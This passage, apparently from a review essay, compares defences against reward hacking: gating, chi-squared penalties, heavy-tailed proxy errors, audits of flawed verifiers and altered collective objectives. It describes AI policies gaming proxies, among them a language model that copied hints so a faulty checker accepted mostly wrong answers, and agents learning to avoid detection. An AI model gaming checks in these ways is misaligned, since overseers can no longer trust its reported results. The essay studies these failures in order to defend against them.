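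The last row shows Trust-Anchored Gating, the remedy Li and colleagues propose. A wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct and brief answer earns 1. Under this rule, working earns about 0.51 in the guessing example and guessing earns 0.10. The token penalty in s³ has a similar effect, since a failing team there gains nothing by saving tokens. It matters that a long correct answer still earns something, since a rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and brief ended at 21.9% in the brevity test.

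To choose the main reward, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and selects the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. The reasoning is that a model often exploits an easy reward through behaviour it would otherwise almost never show. This procedure picked correctness in every test, but a small change in behaviour does not prove that a reward serves the purpose. A designer who already knows which reward matters most can skip this step. Gating cannot repair a faulty correctness check, and it does not help when several priorities matter equally.

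### Staying close to trusted behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan) starts from a base policy that the designer already trusts. One of its examples is a simulated motorway with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But self-driving cars trained on speed alone blocked the slip roads. This sped up traffic on the motorway and left the drivers stuck behind those cars waiting indefinitely.

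Human drivers hardly ever block a slip road, so the correlation between speed and short journeys says little about what happens when they do. The method therefore penalises the new policy for departing from the base policy. It maximises

J − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J is the expected proxy reward, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies behave by comparing how often each reaches a state and takes a given action there. The penalty is smaller when the proxy tracks the true reward more closely.

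The method comes with a guarantee. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward rises by at least

(1/r)(d − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)

where d is the rise in the proxy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2. If √χ² is 3, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. If √χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee also requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does.

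Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actions that the new and base policies choose instead. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and base probabilities, so it grows slowly when behaviour becomes very unusual. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that the base policy enters 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and √χ² is 4.9. If the base policy enters it only 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 3.9 and √χ² rises to 50.

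Comparing actions alone can also miss large changes in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The team compared true rewards across several tasks. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
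|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

For the language model, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states and actions together. A larger scoring model served as the true reward. The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in every task. In traffic and glucose control, it also achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic task it achieved about a tenth, perhaps because the best policy there is very different from the base policy. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to estimate r to choose this weight.

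Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak. They treat every reward with the right correlation as a possible true reward and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gives a lower bound of

r·d − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − d²)

which is never below the earlier one. With r at 0.8 and both d and √χ² at 2, it guarantees a rise of 1.6 instead of 1.0. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in all their test environments, as one would expect from a method that optimises the worst case. They still have to assume a value for r, and where the base policy never goes, the worst case has no floor.

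A KL penalty can fail even more completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true quality plus an error and examines how common very large errors are. Suppose a scoring model overrates one in a million of the original model's answers by 10,000 points, and one in a billion by a million points. A policy that gives the first kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts gains 10 points on average, at a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.006. A policy that gives the second kind once in 100,000 attempts gains the same 10 points at a divergence of about 0.00008. If errors keep growing like this as they get rarer, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while behaving almost exactly like the original model, and its true quality need not improve.

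Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. The errors in this example have no finite standard deviation, so the χ² penalty would shrink too, with √χ² falling from about 1 to 0.3. The trick stops working if large errors are much rarer. For instance, if the chance of an error above x falls as e^(−x), no policy can gain 10 points at a KL divergence below about 7.6.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two scoring models and found mostly light ones. For one model, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Their theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Capping the reward rules out the failure that heavy tails cause, but not reward hacking in general. The rewards for brevity and negative answers were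 hacked even though they could never exceed 1.

### Measurements kept out of training

Even a correct-or-incorrect reward can mislead if the program that checks the answers makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 100 answers. All of them may be correct, or 40 may be wrong, but the recorded answers and rewards are the same in both cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no monitor can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Collecting more records or trying new problems with the same checker doesn't help, so someone has to judge correctness in another way.

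Moya and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so a model could pass by copying it. The team first trained the model on a mixture that included such copying, then trained it further on the checker's reward. Afterward, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

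The team then audited accepted answers by comparing every digit with the correct result. Their method adjusts training to make the wrong answers found in audits less likely, but removes any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in acceptance. If the acceptance rate stays the same, fewer wrong answers among those accepted means more correct ones. The model answered 97.2% of the test prompts correctly when the team audited all accepted answers, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

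These audits became part of the training signal and could no longer serve as an independent test, so the team measured correctness on separate test prompts instead. Their theory also assumes that auditors make no mistakes and that the checker never rejects a correct answer. The digit task suits audits unusually well because nearly all the errors come from one trick. If a penalty applies only to detected gaming, training can teach agents to avoid detection instead of to stop gaming.

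Audits need larger samples to catch rare errors. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no wrong answers. For a sample of 150, the chance is about 5%.

Auditing agents one at a time can miss a failure of the whole group, however many agents are audited. If ten fishing fleets each raise their catch by a tonne, an auditor who visits any one of them finds accurate records and a better result. The auditor would have to count the remaining fish to see the damage. The equivalent check for the pool of credits is to measure how much useful work the whole team completes in a day.

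Such audits need access to everything the agents affect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations operate under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs. In the first setting, the organisation can inspect the whole system. In the other two, failures between agents can arise beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, so an audit depends on an agreement to share records. The report also lists multi-agent evaluation among the methods that still need research.

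### Training on an altered collective objective

Training on a slightly different objective can sometimes improve results on the original one. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, a 2023 workshop paper, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues let agents share their rewards with one another. The designer supplies a collective objective, and the agents learn how much reward to share so that their self-interested choices serve it.

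In a traffic test, four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. Each route has one section that takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using it. If two drivers take each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. If a shortcut from A to B takes no time, all four drivers have an incentive to use both congested sections, and everyone needs 80 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer.

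Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers on total travel time and, separately, on total time plus a penalty for unequal times. Over ten runs, the version with the penalty produced shorter journeys. They suggest that the penalty made the best solution easier to find.

In the best arrangement, two drivers take each route and every driver spends 65 minutes, for a total of 260. If one driver switches to the shortcut, the total rises only to 265, a difference that a learner could easily miss. But the four times are now 50, 65, 75 and 75 minutes, and the inequality penalty adds another 35, so the altered objective separates the two arrangements by 40 instead of 5. Equality alone would be a poor objective, since 80 minutes for everyone is also perfectly equal.

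In Cleanup, seven agents trained to maximize total reward minus a measure of inequality earned about as much in total as agents that each received the group's total reward, and divided it more equally. Agents that shared rewards only to raise the total did not learn to harvest efficiently. The agents trained on the combined objective also earned the highest average reward in tests with unfamiliar partners, slightly more than agents trained in those tests. Kwon and colleagues suspect that taking turns at cleaning made these agents more adaptable. They did only three training runs per objective, and the agents trained in the tests may not have finished learning.

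The benefit was an exception in the traffic experiments, where training on the objective itself worked best for inequality, carbon emissions and the combined objective. Sharing also has no effect if all agents already receive the same reward, because taking a weighted average of identical rewards doesn't change them. The evidence that altered objectives prevent gaming is indirect, since neither experiment contained a faulty metric for agents to exploit. The results show only that an altered objective can help learning.

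### Letting affected people revise the metric

The people a metric affects often notice what it leaves out. Patients at the English eye clinic could see that their follow-up appointments kept being rescheduled, and emergency patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed. If such people could change the metric, its designer would not have to foresee every fault.

The evidence for this defence is much weaker than for the others. Kwon and colleagues chose their own collective objectives and leave open where such objectives should come from. They suggest that people could describe their goals in ordinary language, or that a model could learn them from human feedback, but they tested neither. The documented corrections to Avalon-M1's environments show that repeated revision finds many faults, but the developers made those corrections themselves, so we can infer little from them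 about what affected people would have changed.

A trial would have to compare a metric that can be revised by the people it affects with one that stays fixed, and judge both by a measure that neither group controls. Without that separate measure, a revision that makes the target easier would look like progress. Waiting-time targets affect hospital managers as well as patients, and the managers might vote to leave out the hardest cases. In the credits example, the owner of an urgent job would have a good reason to ask for an exception to the rule against overuse, and so would anyone else who could call a job urgent.

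### What each defence costs

| Defence | What the designer has to supply | What it can cost in results |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on known tricks | a list of the tricks and a way to block them | useful actions that the limit also blocks |
| Additional rewards only after success on the main task | a choice of main task, or a short training run for each reward | 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy in the brevity tests |
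| Penalty for leaving trusted behaviour | a trusted policy, and usually an extra network to estimate the departure | about nine-tenths of the possible improvement in the pandemic task |
| Audits | independent judgements, for a quarter of accepted answers in the cheapest version tested | little in the digit task, but labour for every judgement |
| Altered collective objective | a suitable second aim, and agents whose rewards differ | longer journeys when the aim was equality or low emissions |
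| Revision by affected people | their time, and rules about who may change what | scores from before and after a revision are hard to compare |

Audits are the hardest of these defences to do without. A designer who chooses any other defence still needs an independent measurement to check it, because the metric would rise whether or not the defence worked.
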